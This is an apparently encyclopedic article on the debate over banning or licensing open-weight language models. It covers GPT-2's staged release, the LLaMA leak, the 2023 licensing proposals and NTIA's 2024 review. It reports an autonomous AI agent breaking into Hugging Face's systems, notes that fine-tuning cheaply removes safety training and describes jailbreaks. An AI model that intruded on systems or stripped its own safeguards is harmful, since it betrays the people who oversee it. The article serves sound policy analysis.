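# Proposals to ban open-source language models, and the fear that bans would leave the best models to a few corporations

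## What open-weight models are and what a ban could mean

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model that anyone can download, modify and run on their own machines. A closed model stays on the computers of its developer or a licensed host, and people can use it only as a service. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, can be either. Since 2019, researchers, officials and companies have argued about whether developers should be free to publish the most capable ones, called frontier models. Supporters of limits point to misuse and to the fact that nobody can recall a model once copies are in circulation. Opponents think these fears are exaggerated and expect limits to leave the best models to the few corporations that sell access to closed ones.

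A language model consists mostly of numbers called weights, which hold whatever the model has learned. When a user types a question, software converts the text into numbers, combines them with the weights in a long fixed sequence of multiplications and additions, and produces the next fragment of text. It then repeats the procedure for the fragment after that. To train the model, the developer runs it over very large amounts of text and repeatedly makes slight adjustments to the weights so that its predictions improve. Engineers measure this effort as training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it took, and several laws use that number to determine which models they cover. Training a frontier model is extremely expensive, but copying one costs little because the finished weights are just files, and anyone who has them and enough hardware can run the model.

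People often call any open-weight model "open-source", which is strictly a mistake. The Open Source Initiative, which sets standards for open-source licences, says that everyone must be free to use, study, modify and share an open-source AI system for any purpose. The developer must also release the weights, the full code, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that many "open" releases leave out the data or part of the code, so users can alter the model but cannot rebuild it. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026), a study of a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own hardware, found "purists" who insist on the strict standard and "pragmatists" who welcome any release they can use. The distinction matters little for arguments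 about misuse, since the weights are enough to run and change a model. It matters more in law, because an exemption for "open-source" models, read strictly, covers far fewer systems than the phrase suggests.

### One request by two routes

In July 2026 the staff of Hugging Face, the company that runs the central repository for open models, had to work out what an autonomous AI agent had done after breaking into their systems. The log of its actions ran to more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the staff used language models to reconstruct the timeline from the log and see which credentials the agent had touched. They ended up trying the task by both routes.

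They began with closed models, which run on the provider's servers. The provider can screen incoming requests, train the model to decline certain tasks, check answers before sending them, and keep records to review later. These measures are called safeguards. In this case the safeguards blocked the work, because the log was full of real attack commands and they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Fortune (2026) identified the models as Opus and Fable, both from the American company Anthropic.

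The staff then loaded GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, onto Hugging Face's own machines and ran the analysis there. Z.ai received nothing and had no chance to object. The attack data and the credentials it contained never left Hugging Face's environment. Hugging Face added that it was not arguing against safeguards on hosted models.

The developer of a closed model can still monitor or refuse its use, update it and withdraw it. Anthropic has done all of these. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic required 30 days' retention of customer data for Fable 5 so that it could study jailbreaks (tricks for getting past safeguards) and close them off. The same statement records that on 12 June 2026 the company received a government order barring any foreign national from Fable 5 and the related Mythos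 5, and that it switched off both models for every customer in the world. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic did this because it could not check each user's nationality in real time.

An order of this sort could not have had the same effect on GLM-5.2. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) says open models differ from closed ones partly because the developer does not see how people use the model and cannot rescind access. The developer can publish an improved version, but users may keep the old one. It can ask repositories to stop distributing the files, but existing copies remain. Licence terms still apply, but users may ignore them. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's models were used in Chinese military work although the licence forbade it.

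Releasing a model's weights gives users roughly the control that the developer gives up. Anyone with the weights can inspect the model's inner workings, which helps researchers study how models represent things or why they fail. Users can also adapt the model to a language or a trade, keep confidential records on their own premises, stay on one version for as long as they like, and change supplier. All this takes hardware and skill, and the forum members Lee and colleagues studied complained that the learning curve was steep and that closed models still performed better.

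Many people who use open models don't download them but rent access from a cloud company that has. The host knows which model it is running and can refuse customers, even though the original developer can't see how the model is being used. A ban could be enforced against hosts because they are companies that regulators can find and penalize.

Users adapt models mainly by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. A hospital might use its own discharge letters, which would adjust the weights so that the model writes in that style. If the examples show the model complying with requests that its developer trained it to refuse, it becomes less likely to refuse them, and Özcan and colleagues say this takes minimal cost and effort. They also cite research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training, and standard evaluations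 often missed the change. Some closed developers also sell fine-tuning, which Kapoor and colleagues say raises similar problems, but those developers decide which methods to offer and can stop offering them.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends many questions to a strong "teacher" model and trains a "student" to reproduce its answers. The developer doesn't need the teacher's weights, so the student can acquire some of the abilities of even a closed model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in a statement Anthropic published in July 2026 that distillation takes much less computation than training from scratch and can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier, though not past it. Distillation is also an ordinary technique, and NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter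 that companies signed in defence of open models, asks lawmakers to pursue unlawful extraction from closed models without restricting the method itself.

### What people call a ban

Proposals to restrict open models range from labelling requirements to prison sentences. The table lists them roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Measure | What it demands | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of use | A business states which model its product runs on | Businesses that use or host the model |
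| Official warning | Nothing; an agency publishes its concerns | Nobody in law, though cautious users and hosts may drop the model |
| Exclusion from government purchasing | Public bodies, and perhaps their contractors, do not buy or run the model | Government users and their suppliers |
| Mandatory testing before release | The developer submits the model to tests for dangerous abilities | Developers |
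| Liability for later misuse | Whoever released the model pays for harm that others do with it | Developers, possibly hosts |
| Rules on hosting | Repositories and cloud companies do not distribute or run certain models | Hosts |
| Licensing | Nobody trains or releases a covered model without an authority's prior permission | Developers |
| Criminal prohibition | Publishing, importing or using a covered model is an offence | Developers, hosts or users, depending on the wording |

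How restrictive a measure is depends on its details, and testing is the clearest example. A rule that only requires developers to publish test results provides information, while a rule that blocks the release of models that fail works much like licensing. The likely testers are the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States and the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in Britain, both government bodies that examine new models. The US government already has a review for frontier models, which it describes as voluntary. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, reported that open-weight models from American companies are exempt. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the administration's framework a de facto licensing system and notes that the government has not released its text.

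A Massachusetts bill, in the version that Anthropic endorsed, would have required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). This makes sense for a closed service, because the developer can act on a bad result. But if thousands of people have already copied a model's weights, a bad result months after release would mostly just inform them about the model they have.

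Holding publishers liable for how people use their open models could have much the same effect as a ban, even though it would not prohibit publication. The publisher of an open model cannot see who uses it or cut anyone off, so it would be liable for conduct it cannot prevent. A company might therefore reasonably decide not to publish.

Rules on hosting work through intermediaries. An essay in Tech Policy Press argues that a ban need not target individual users, because they get dangerous models from platforms such as Hugging Face or run them on servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which the law can reach. A prohibition on use goes further and raises questions of scope, some of which appear in the Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea*. For example, a ban on Chinese models might or might not cover an American firm that runs one on its own local servers,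 a version improved by an American start-up, or a derivative hosted in Europe. Licensing and prohibition also raise a constitutional question in the United States. Vagle (2026) observes in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it is unclear whether weights count as speech.

Measures can also target particular models or companies. In July 2026, when the release of the Chinese model Kimi K3 set off a dispute in Washington, the options discussed included trade block-lists, security warnings and an executive order, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible*. The best-known American block-list is the Commerce Department's Entity List, which names foreign organisations that cannot receive controlled US goods or technology without a licence. A listing limits what Americans may send to a company but does not, on its face, stop them from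 downloading what the company gives away. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* cites a New York Times report that the White House preferred to ban only specific models.

People who agree on every fact can still disagree about whether someone "wants a ban." Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and in the same statement he called for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Masnick (2026) replied in a headline on the technology blog Techdirt that the company just wanted to ban everything that makes such models good.

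### Four kinds of corporate control

The fear that bans would hand AI to a few corporations is also vague. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) describes the current fight as one over who may build, copy and distribute AI, and who may decide when any of that becomes a security threat. Those questions have different answers, so it helps to separate control over training, access, revenue and rules.

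Publishing weights does little to spread control over training, which stays with whoever can produce the best models. Lee and colleagues cite earlier work which found that even the most open releases leave research and development out of most people's reach, because it still requires data-centre-scale computing power. Distillation loosens this control somewhat for those who already have a fair amount of hardware.

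The developer of a closed model alone decides who may use it and for what. Kapoor and colleagues stress that this includes deciding what counts as acceptable behaviour for everybody. Open weights let users make much of this decision themselves. Governments can also control access. In June 2026 Anthropic temporarily lost control over access to its own products, and its customers did not gain that control.

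The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* explains that when a model's weights are public, any firm with servers can sell access to it, and competition among these hosts pushes prices towards the cost of computing. The Open Source Initiative argues that without open models, start-ups would depend on a few closed services whose owners set the price. An open model can bring in a lot of money, but much of it may go to cloud companies and chip makers, which are also large businesses.

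Another concern is regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the companies they regulate instead of the public. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models, which compete with them on price. Anthropic says publicly that it does not seek a ban. According to the same article, most of the big companies defending open weights have business interests in them. Companies with a stake in a rule may still be right about whether it is a good one.

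These kinds of control do not always go together. A rule might change who earns the money without changing who trains the models, and a company can give away its weights and still have a strong influence on how the law is written.

### The claims in dispute

Critics of restriction claim that fear about safety drives rules that go further than the danger warrants, and that these rules concentrate control. Masnick makes the first claim about the American debate over Chinese models, which he likens to the campaign against TikTok. Testing that claim requires an estimate of marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what existing tools, models and information already allow. On the second, the signatories of the NVIDIA letter warn that reliance on a small number of closed models leaves critical technology with a few providers. Amodei concedes part of this, writing that banning American businesses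 from using open-weight models would protect US AI companies from competition.

Whether the fear behind a ban is well founded is a separate question from whether the ban would entrench the largest companies. A ban could respond to a real danger and still entrench them, in which case the public would have to weigh one harm against the other. A ban could also have little basis and leave the market as it was.

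An argument against both is that releasing a model's weights is irreversible. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) gave an early version of it, arguing that open release will tend to carry more risk than access through a service the developer supervises. The developer of a closed model can correct a mistake after seeing the first harm, but published weights can't be recalled. On this view, if the possible harm is grave enough, the time to act is before release, even though the evidence will be incomplete. Özcan and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open models, but that this didn't prove the models safe, and that waiting for clear evidence could be a serious mistake.

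The argument from irreversibility needs a threshold for how likely and how severe the harm must be. Every publication is irreversible, so without a threshold the same reasoning would forbid releasing anything. The argument also depends on whether wide access helps attackers more than defenders. The NVIDIA letter argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Amodei doubts that this holds for biology, where he fears that a capable model could help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while building a defence would take years even in the best case.

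## GPT-2, the LLaMA leak and the licensing proposals of 2023

The dispute over open weights took shape between 2019 and 2023. Anyone can now download far stronger models than those at issue then, but most of the arguments in later disputes had already appeared in nearly their present form by the end of 2023. The early cases show how well those arguments fitted the facts.

### OpenAI holds back GPT-2

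On 14 February 2019 OpenAI, then known mainly as a research laboratory, announced a language model called GPT-2 and declined to release it. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. It could write a page or more of coherent text, but it was unreliable. About half of its attempts on familiar topics were reasonable, and it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

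OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others online, fill social media with abusive or faked posts, and automate spam and phishing. It therefore withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the dataset, and released a much smaller version. OpenAI called this an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model. It hoped to limit who did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the consequences. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, were among those named on OpenAI's post about the decision.

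OpenAI then published the larger versions one at a time.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | OpenAI's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Researchers could experiment while the larger versions stayed private |
| May | 355 million | Riskier than the smallest version, but many others could already train an equivalent |
| August | 774 million | Little evidence of misuse, and many useful applications |
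| November | 1.5 billion | Only slightly more convincing than the previous version, and still no strong evidence of misuse |

OpenAI's first posts listed the three smaller GPT-2 models at 117, 345 and 762 million parameters, but its later documents use the figures in the table. Synced (2019) dates the final release to 5 November.

Many researchers thought the caution was a publicity stunt. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, reported that most academics in the field had reacted badly, saying that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI could only be after media attention. In tweets collected by Packt Hub, the machine-learning researcher Anima Anandkumar accused OpenAI of spreading fear and obstructing reproducibility, and Mark Riedl, another researcher, wrote that withholding the model made it look more impressive while preventing replication.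 These complaints are somewhat at odds, since withholding a model that was nothing special would be a small loss to science. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision, arguing that faking had never been so easy and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth.

During the nine months, OpenAI gathered evidence, partly through four universities and institutes. Researchers at Cornell tested whether people believed GPT-2 articles that a person had selected from its outputs, as a propagandist might. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group found the articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. In a later survey, the full model's text scored 6.91 out of 10 for credibility and the 774-million-parameter version's scored 6.72. In an early case of reasoning about marginal risk, OpenAI treated the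 small gap as a reason to publish the full model, since the smaller version was already public and posed most of the danger, if there was any.

A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material and got usable propaganda for each. OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's output, but it had estimated in August that a working system might need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. If a detector misjudged human and machine text equally often, a website screening a million human-written posts would wrongly flag 50,000 of them at 95% accuracy, 1,000 at 99.9% and 100 at 99.99%.

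OpenAI's staff looked for misuse of GPT-2 by monitoring public forums where people organise disinformation and harassment. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, report that they found some talk of misuse, mostly from people with little technical understanding, and that it had declined by mid-May. They found no clear sharing of malicious code and no large-scale misuse. They also acknowledge that this method cannot reveal what states or sophisticated criminals are doing, and that several governments had experimented with GPT-2.

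Meanwhile, more than five groups told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2, and NVIDIA trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. A student in Munich built a copy and decided not to publish it, while a group of students published theirs, partly to show that it could be done. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that secrecy was no longer workable. Clark told MIT Technology Review that the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research and that OpenAI was creating one. In the same article, Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, applauded the intention but doubted that it had needed so much fanfare.

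### The LLaMA leak

Staged release only works if the later stages stay private until their planned release. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later, but according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), they leaked after 12 days. The weights of a Meta language model then leaked too.

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, whose largest version had 65 billion parameters, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* reports that on 3 March, about a week after the first applications, a file-sharing link to the model appeared on the forum 4chan. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called this the first time a major technology company's proprietary model had leaked to the public. According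 to Fortune (2023), Meta said it would continue its open research despite the leak.

Meta gave copies of LLaMA to people it had approved and relied on them to keep to the terms, but the model leaked almost at once. People often cite LLaMA as a lesson about open release, though Meta had tried something between open and closed release.

On 6 June Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, who led the Senate's subcommittee on privacy and technology, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, with nine questions to answer by 15 June (US Senate, 2023). They asked what risk assessment Meta had made before it gave out the weights, how many researchers it had approved and how it had vetted them, and what it had done since to trace the copies. They also asked whether Meta had considered keeping the model on its own servers, whether it had any rule for deciding that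 a model was too capable to publish, and whether it had trained LLaMA on its users' data.

The senators mainly relied on a comparison between ChatGPT and LLaMA. When a user asked for a note pretending to be from someone's son who needed money, ChatGPT refused and LLaMA wrote it. This shows that LLaMA had weaker safeguards, but much less about harm, because a scammer can write such a note in two minutes without help. The letter's examples of actual LLaMA use were people automating their Tinder conversations and a Stanford chatbot that its makers withdrew after it gave false and troubling answers. The worst abuses it described involved other models, including sexual images made with Stable Diffusion and material produced with ChatGPT, which is closed. The letter also appears to misstate a figure. It says that 96% of pornographic deepfakes feature women, but the headline of the article in its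 footnote says that 96% of deepfake videos are pornographic.

In the same letter, Blumenthal and Hawley acknowledged that centralising AI expertise could entrench the established technology firms, and that open models could help keep a few corporations from dominating the field. They criticised Meta for showing so little sign of having considered the risks.

Experts told VentureBeat that the letter was a threat to open-source AI, coming just as Congress was making AI regulation a priority. They had some reason to worry. *Hawley Announces Guiding Principles for Future AI Legislation*, released by the senator's office the following day, proposes that anyone working on generative AI models should need a licence. As worded, this principle sets no minimum size, so it would apply to a university laboratory as well as to OpenAI.

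### The case for licensing

The most famous request for licensing came from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. On 16 May 2023 he told Blumenthal and Hawley's subcommittee that the government should consider a new agency to license AI efforts above a certain level of capability, with the power to revoke licences. He added that he did not want rules to slow down smaller companies or open-source work. *Certified Safe* (2024), a study of approval regulation, lists Altman among the supporters of licensing, along with Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, and the two senators. The senators' joint framework would have made a licence conditional on risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and incident reporting.

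The fullest argument came in July. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, start from models that could be dangerous enough to threaten public safety, for example by letting a non-expert design and make a biological weapon. They think that rules for particular sectors, such as policing or infrastructure, would miss much of this danger. New abilities can appear unexpectedly, and testers may overlook them. Users keep finding ways around safeguards. Models also spread, and the paper gives LLaMA as an example: within weeks of the leak, researchers at Stanford spent less than $600 on training it to imitate ChatGPT. They took the result offline, but the instructions for rebuilding it stayed on the internet. (Anderljung and colleagues note that such imitations turned out to be weaker than the original.)

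The paper proposes that governments first help develop safety standards and require companies to disclose more about their models, with audits and protection for whistleblowers. Companies could certify themselves voluntarily. If that proved inadequate, a supervisory authority could publicly name developers that broke the rules, and fine them. Licences would come last and only for the highest-risk work, where the evidence pointed to large-scale harm and milder measures seemed insufficient. The paper warns that licensing the models of 2023 might impose burdens disproportionate to their risks. As a starting point, it suggests exempting any model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, an amount that perhaps no developer had yet used.

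A licence might cover only deployment, as with the sale of medicines, or development as well, because thieves can steal a model before its release. The paper also outlines how a safety assessment should determine what the developer may do. The right-hand column below shows what this would mean for someone who wants to publish weights.

| Result of the assessment | What the developer may do | Consequence for open weights |
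|---|---|---|
| No severe risk, even after likely modifications | Deploy without extra limits | Publication can go ahead |
| No severe risk found, but real uncertainty | Deploy with close monitoring and limits on who gets the weights, perhaps for 12 months | Publication waits |
| Severe risks in some uses, safe in others | Deploy with identity checks on users and limits on fine-tuning | Publication is impossible in practice |
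| Severe risks that safeguards cannot control | Keep the model private, and perhaps delete it | Publication is impossible |

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, by Elizabeth Seger and a group that included some of the same researchers, followed in the autumn and dealt specifically with open release. Seger and her co-authors say they are not calling existing models too risky to publish. They think some future models will be, "at least initially", and that developers should assume, when assessing each model, that people will remove its safeguards and fine-tune it. For ordinary software, publishing the code tends to help defenders more than attackers. They expect the balance to shift toward attackers for powerful models, whose flaws take longer to study and fix.

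Seger and her co-authors spend at least as much effort on alternatives. A developer could release a model in stages, as OpenAI did, and watch how people use it. It could give vetted researchers a copy with a unique fingerprint, so that a leak could be traced, or a special interface that allows deeper study without handing over the weights. Outside programmers could build plug-ins for a closed model, subject to review. These options let the developer decide who gets access, and Seger and her co-authors warn that companies may favour researchers who suit their market interests, or steer the research through the permissions they grant. They suggest that an independent body could decide instead.

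The paper considers both liability and licensing as ways to enforce all this. Courts could make developers pay for harms they should have foreseen or could have avoided with due care. Liability is more flexible and usually less onerous than a licence, but it comes too late for a model that is already public, and victims may struggle to prove the developer's connection to the harm when a criminal has misused the model. A licence can stop a release, but it costs more to comply with, and the paper accepts that the industry might capture the regulator.

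### The replies

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, published *Why AI Will Save the World* on the same day as the senators' letter. He borrowed an economists' model called "bootleggers and Baptists", in which Baptists supported bans on alcohol because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers profited because the bans closed their legal competitors. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists were people who sincerely fear AI, and the bootleggers were chief executives who would earn more if the government licensed a few AI companies and shut out start-ups and open source. He wanted open-source AI to spread freely.

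Jeremy Howard, who had reported the quarrel over GPT-2 in 2019, answered *Frontier AI Regulation* in July with *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*. He argued that a language model is a general-purpose tool, like a computer, so no developer can guarantee that it is safe in every use, and the law should deal with harmful uses instead of development. He also argued that licensing would restrict who has access to a model's dangerous abilities without removing them, because the company that trains a model holds its weights and can use everything it is able to do, while customers get a restricted service.

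In October Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, told the Australian Financial Review that some large companies were encouraging fear of human extinction because they would rather not compete with open source. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote on social media that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were lobbying for rules that would leave a few companies in control of AI. Both signed Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* at the end of that month. The statement accepts that open models carry risks, but adds that closed ones do too and that public scrutiny tends to make technology safer. It also warns that rushing into the wrong kind of regulation can concentrate power.

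These writers differ in tone and emphasis, but one can assemble a common argument from them:

1. The danger behind the licensing proposals is smaller than their supporters claim.
2. The companies that ask for licensing would profit from it.
3. A licence would weigh more heavily on small and open developers than on large closed ones.
4. Licensing would therefore leave the strongest models with a few companies.
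5. That concentration would do more harm than licensing would prevent.

If all of this is true, governments should not license AI models.

### How far GPT-2 supports the charge of exaggeration

People who say developers exaggerate the dangers of their models usually cite GPT-2. OpenAI feared that people would use the model to produce fake text in bulk, but after nine months it had seen no strong evidence of this. However, it reached this conclusion before it released the full model, so the evidence covers only the smaller versions and any copies others had made. It is also limited to misuse that people discussed or carried out where OpenAI could see it. OpenAI had never claimed to know that misuse would follow, and a precaution can be reasonable even if the harm doesn't occur.

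One false alarm should still lower your trust in later warnings. Suppose you have no idea how often developers' warnings about their own models turn out to be right, so you treat every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. Your estimate of the chance that the next warning is right is then one half. After one warning proves wrong, Laplace's rule of succession lowers that estimate to one third. That is probably low enough to dismiss another warning about spam, but a one-third chance that a warning about an epidemic is right is still alarming.

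Even this calculation assumes that GPT-2 and later models are comparable, which is doubtful. The fears of 2019 were about persuasive text in bulk, while those of 2023 were about weapons and attacks on infrastructure, which depend on abilities that GPT-2 plainly lacked. Its record gives no reason to think a much stronger model is either safe or dangerous, so someone has to test the stronger model to find out.

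The GPT-2 episode undermines any rule that rests on a developer's worry alone. Such a rule would have kept GPT-2 private for longer, with little benefit. The proposal from Anderljung and colleagues avoids this problem because it exempts models trained with far more computation than GPT-2 and makes licensing depend on evidence of severe risk. Hawley's principle includes neither the exemption nor the evidence requirement.

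### Whose interests count

Some supporters of licensing stood to gain from it. OpenAI sold access to closed models, and *Frontier AI Regulation* listed 24 authors, seven of whom gave OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft as an affiliation. But the conclusion of the numbered argument would still follow without the claim about profit. If licensing concentrates power and does more harm than good, it is a bad idea whoever proposes it. The danger, if real, also remains real when someone makes money by warning about it.

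Motives can still be a reason to discount testimony that nobody can check, which included much of what companies said in 2023 about models that only they could examine. Independent testing would remedy that. Motives may also predict how a law will turn out, because well-funded companies have lawyers who attend to the details after the public has lost interest. This is the more serious half of Andreessen's model, and it is a reason to examine those details closely.

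The details in *Frontier AI Regulation* are a poor fit for someone backing regulation for commercial gain. The paper lists regulatory capture and centralised power among the dangers of its own proposal. It recommends subsidies for smaller developers, powers to act against abuses of market dominance, and waiting periods before officials can take jobs with the companies they regulated. Lobbyists could later strip these safeguards out of a bill. OpenAI does not fit that description neatly either, since it opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024.

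Many supporters also had no language models to sell. Matheny of RAND, for example, asked the Senate for rules to stop developers from freely sharing models above a certain size and capability. Academics and non-profit researchers wrote much of both papers. Anderljung and colleagues cite a January 2022 poll in which 52% of Americans favoured having a regulator approve certain AI systems in advance, and a later one that put support at 70%. In Andreessen's terms these people are Baptists, and his account allows for them. But their arguments still need an answer on the merits, beyond the claim that they are useful to bootleggers.

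The defenders of openness had interests of their own. Andreessen's firm invests in start-ups that benefit from free models. LeCun worked for Meta, and the US Senate letter pointed out that he had described open models as key to the company's commercial success. Seger and her co-authors explain that when a company gives away a model, outside programmers improve it for free, the company folds the improvements into its own products, and it can later hire people who already know its tools. Anyone who dismisses Altman's case for licensing because of his motives would have to dismiss LeCun's case for openness for the same reason. The same answer applies to the critics who renewed the charge of capture in the 2026 dispute over Chinese models.

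### What a fixed cost does to a small developer

An example with invented figures illustrates the claim that licensing would hurt small developers most. Suppose a licence requires evaluations, security audits and legal work costing $2 million a year, whatever the size of the developer. That would be 20% of the budget of a developer that spends $10 million a year, but 0.2% of the budget of one that spends $1 billion.

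| Version of the rule | Cost to the $10 million developer | Cost to the $1 billion developer |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone pays in full | 20% of its budget | 0.2% |
| The government pays nine-tenths for small firms | 2% | 0.2% |
| Models under 10^26 FLOP are exempt | Nothing | 0.2%, if it trains a model above the line |

In the first version, the small developer's burden is proportionally 100 times heavier than the large developer's. The small developer might have to give up a fifth of its research, while the large one would barely notice. A subsidy reduces the difference to a factor of ten.

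The exemption seems to remove it. Suppose a rented chip costs $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. A dollar then buys half an hour, or 7.2 × 10^17 operations. If the small developer spent its whole $10 million budget on one training run, it could perform 7.2 × 10^24 operations, about a fourteenth of the threshold. Reaching the threshold would cost roughly $140 million.

But Anderljung and colleagues noticed a gap in the exemption. Someone could download a model just under the threshold and train it further until it passed. They suggest closing the gap with minimal requirements for publishing models that used one or two orders of magnitude less computation than the threshold. If the threshold is 10^26, two orders lower is 10^24, which would bring the $10 million developer back under the rule if it published its weights but leave it exempt if it kept them closed. They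 also suggest that the threshold might fall over time, since better methods get more ability from the same computation, which would gradually bring in more small developers. Critics are therefore right that a modest licensing scheme could grow to cover open developers who posed no obvious threat when it began.

A developer who wants to publish a model's weights also faces a bigger obstacle than money. *Frontier AI Regulation* recommends, among other practices, that developers be able to withdraw a model quickly if it proves dangerous, which they cannot do once the weights are public. If a licence required this, Meta would have been no better placed than a start-up to publish its weights.

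### Would a few companies end up in control?

Licensing would have had less effect on who trains the strongest models than its critics suggested. Seger and her co-authors estimated that computing for a new foundation model cost $10 million to $100 million in 2023, and expected this to rise to $1 billion to $10 billion. At those prices, a $2 million compliance bill would keep out few competitors. The need for computing power, data and skilled staff had already limited their number, whether or not weights were open.

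Howard was right that a licence would determine who may use a strong model in full, and none of the alternatives in the two papers fully replaces what users would lose. Approved researchers might get their special interface, but a small business still could not run the model on its own machines. Seger and her co-authors reply that open release does little to give the public a say in how companies and governments use AI, and they propose citizens' assemblies, more democratic company boards and ordinary regulation instead. These could be valuable, but they would not give a business a model it can keep when its supplier raises the price.

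The argument depends on the remaining claim, that this concentration would be worse than the harm licensing prevents. Nobody in 2023 could show whether that was true, and neither side had measured the danger from the next generation of models. The comparison also depends heavily on the proposal. A licence for everyone who works on generative AI would have immediately burdened developers whose models had done little visible harm. The scheme in *Frontier AI Regulation* would initially have licensed few models or none, so its early burdens and benefits would both have been small.

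Supporters of licensing can answer that the two mistakes are not equally bad, because a government can repeal a licensing requirement but nobody can recall published weights. This is a fair point about the law, but it is weaker in practice. Companies used to protection would have the money and motive to defend it, and by then there might be few open developers left to argue for repeal.

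## The US government's 2024 review of open weights

Nobody in the licensing debate of 2023 had measured how much harm open models would add to what was already possible. On 30 October that year, President Biden told his government to look into it. His *Executive Order 14110* (2023) covered AI policy in general, and section 4.6 dealt with "dual-use foundation models with widely available model weights". A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that people can adapt to many tasks. The order called one dual-use if it had at least tens of billions of parameters and could do, or easily be modified to do, things that seriously threaten security or public health. Its examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control. Safeguards did not exempt a model that had such abilities.

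Section 4.6 ordered a review and imposed no restrictions. The Commerce Department had 270 days to consult the public and report to the president on what people might do by fine-tuning open models or removing their safeguards, how such models help innovation and research, and which voluntary, regulatory or international measures might manage the risks. A separate section required companies to tell the government about their training plans, safety tests and protection of weights for any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Anderljung and colleagues had suggested the same figure as a starting point for licensing.

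The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications and internet policy, conducted the review. It asked for comments in February 2024, received 332, and held two public events. It published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) on 30 July.

### What NTIA concluded

NTIA decided that the evidence did not justify restricting open weights, but it did not rule out restricting them later. On weapons of mass destruction, it found that no existing model, open or closed, gave more help than the information already on the internet. It added that designing a weapon may not be the hardest part, since someone still has to obtain the materials and make it in a laboratory. It was less sure about cyberattacks, where it thought open models might help attackers most in the near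 term with phishing and similar deception.

The minimum model size in the order's definition caused problems for NTIA. People were using far smaller open models to make sexual images of children, and of adults who had not consented, so some of the best-documented abuse fell outside the review. Size was also a poor guide to ability. By the time NTIA reported, Meta had published a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters that beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on several benchmarks.

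NTIA expected open weights to let more businesses build AI products and rely less on the leading firms' closed models. It did not expect much change in who competes at the frontier, given the cost of training.

NTIA considered restricting open weights, promoting them, or monitoring them. It thought restrictions would hamper safety research, might drive talent and investment abroad, and would leave the risks in place if other countries kept publishing. Restrictions would also cut off the evidence needed to decide whether they were wise. Simply promoting openness would leave officials poorly informed about new dangers. NTIA therefore favored monitoring, though it admitted that this would cost the government money and could burden small companies, and that the government could not yet monitor many of the risks or respond to them.

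### The monitoring scheme

NTIA proposed three steps:

1. **Collect evidence.** The government would encourage audits and disclosure, and compel them where appropriate. It would do its own research and pay for outside research. For each risk, it would keep a file with indicators, thresholds, and the responses it might make if an indicator crossed its threshold.
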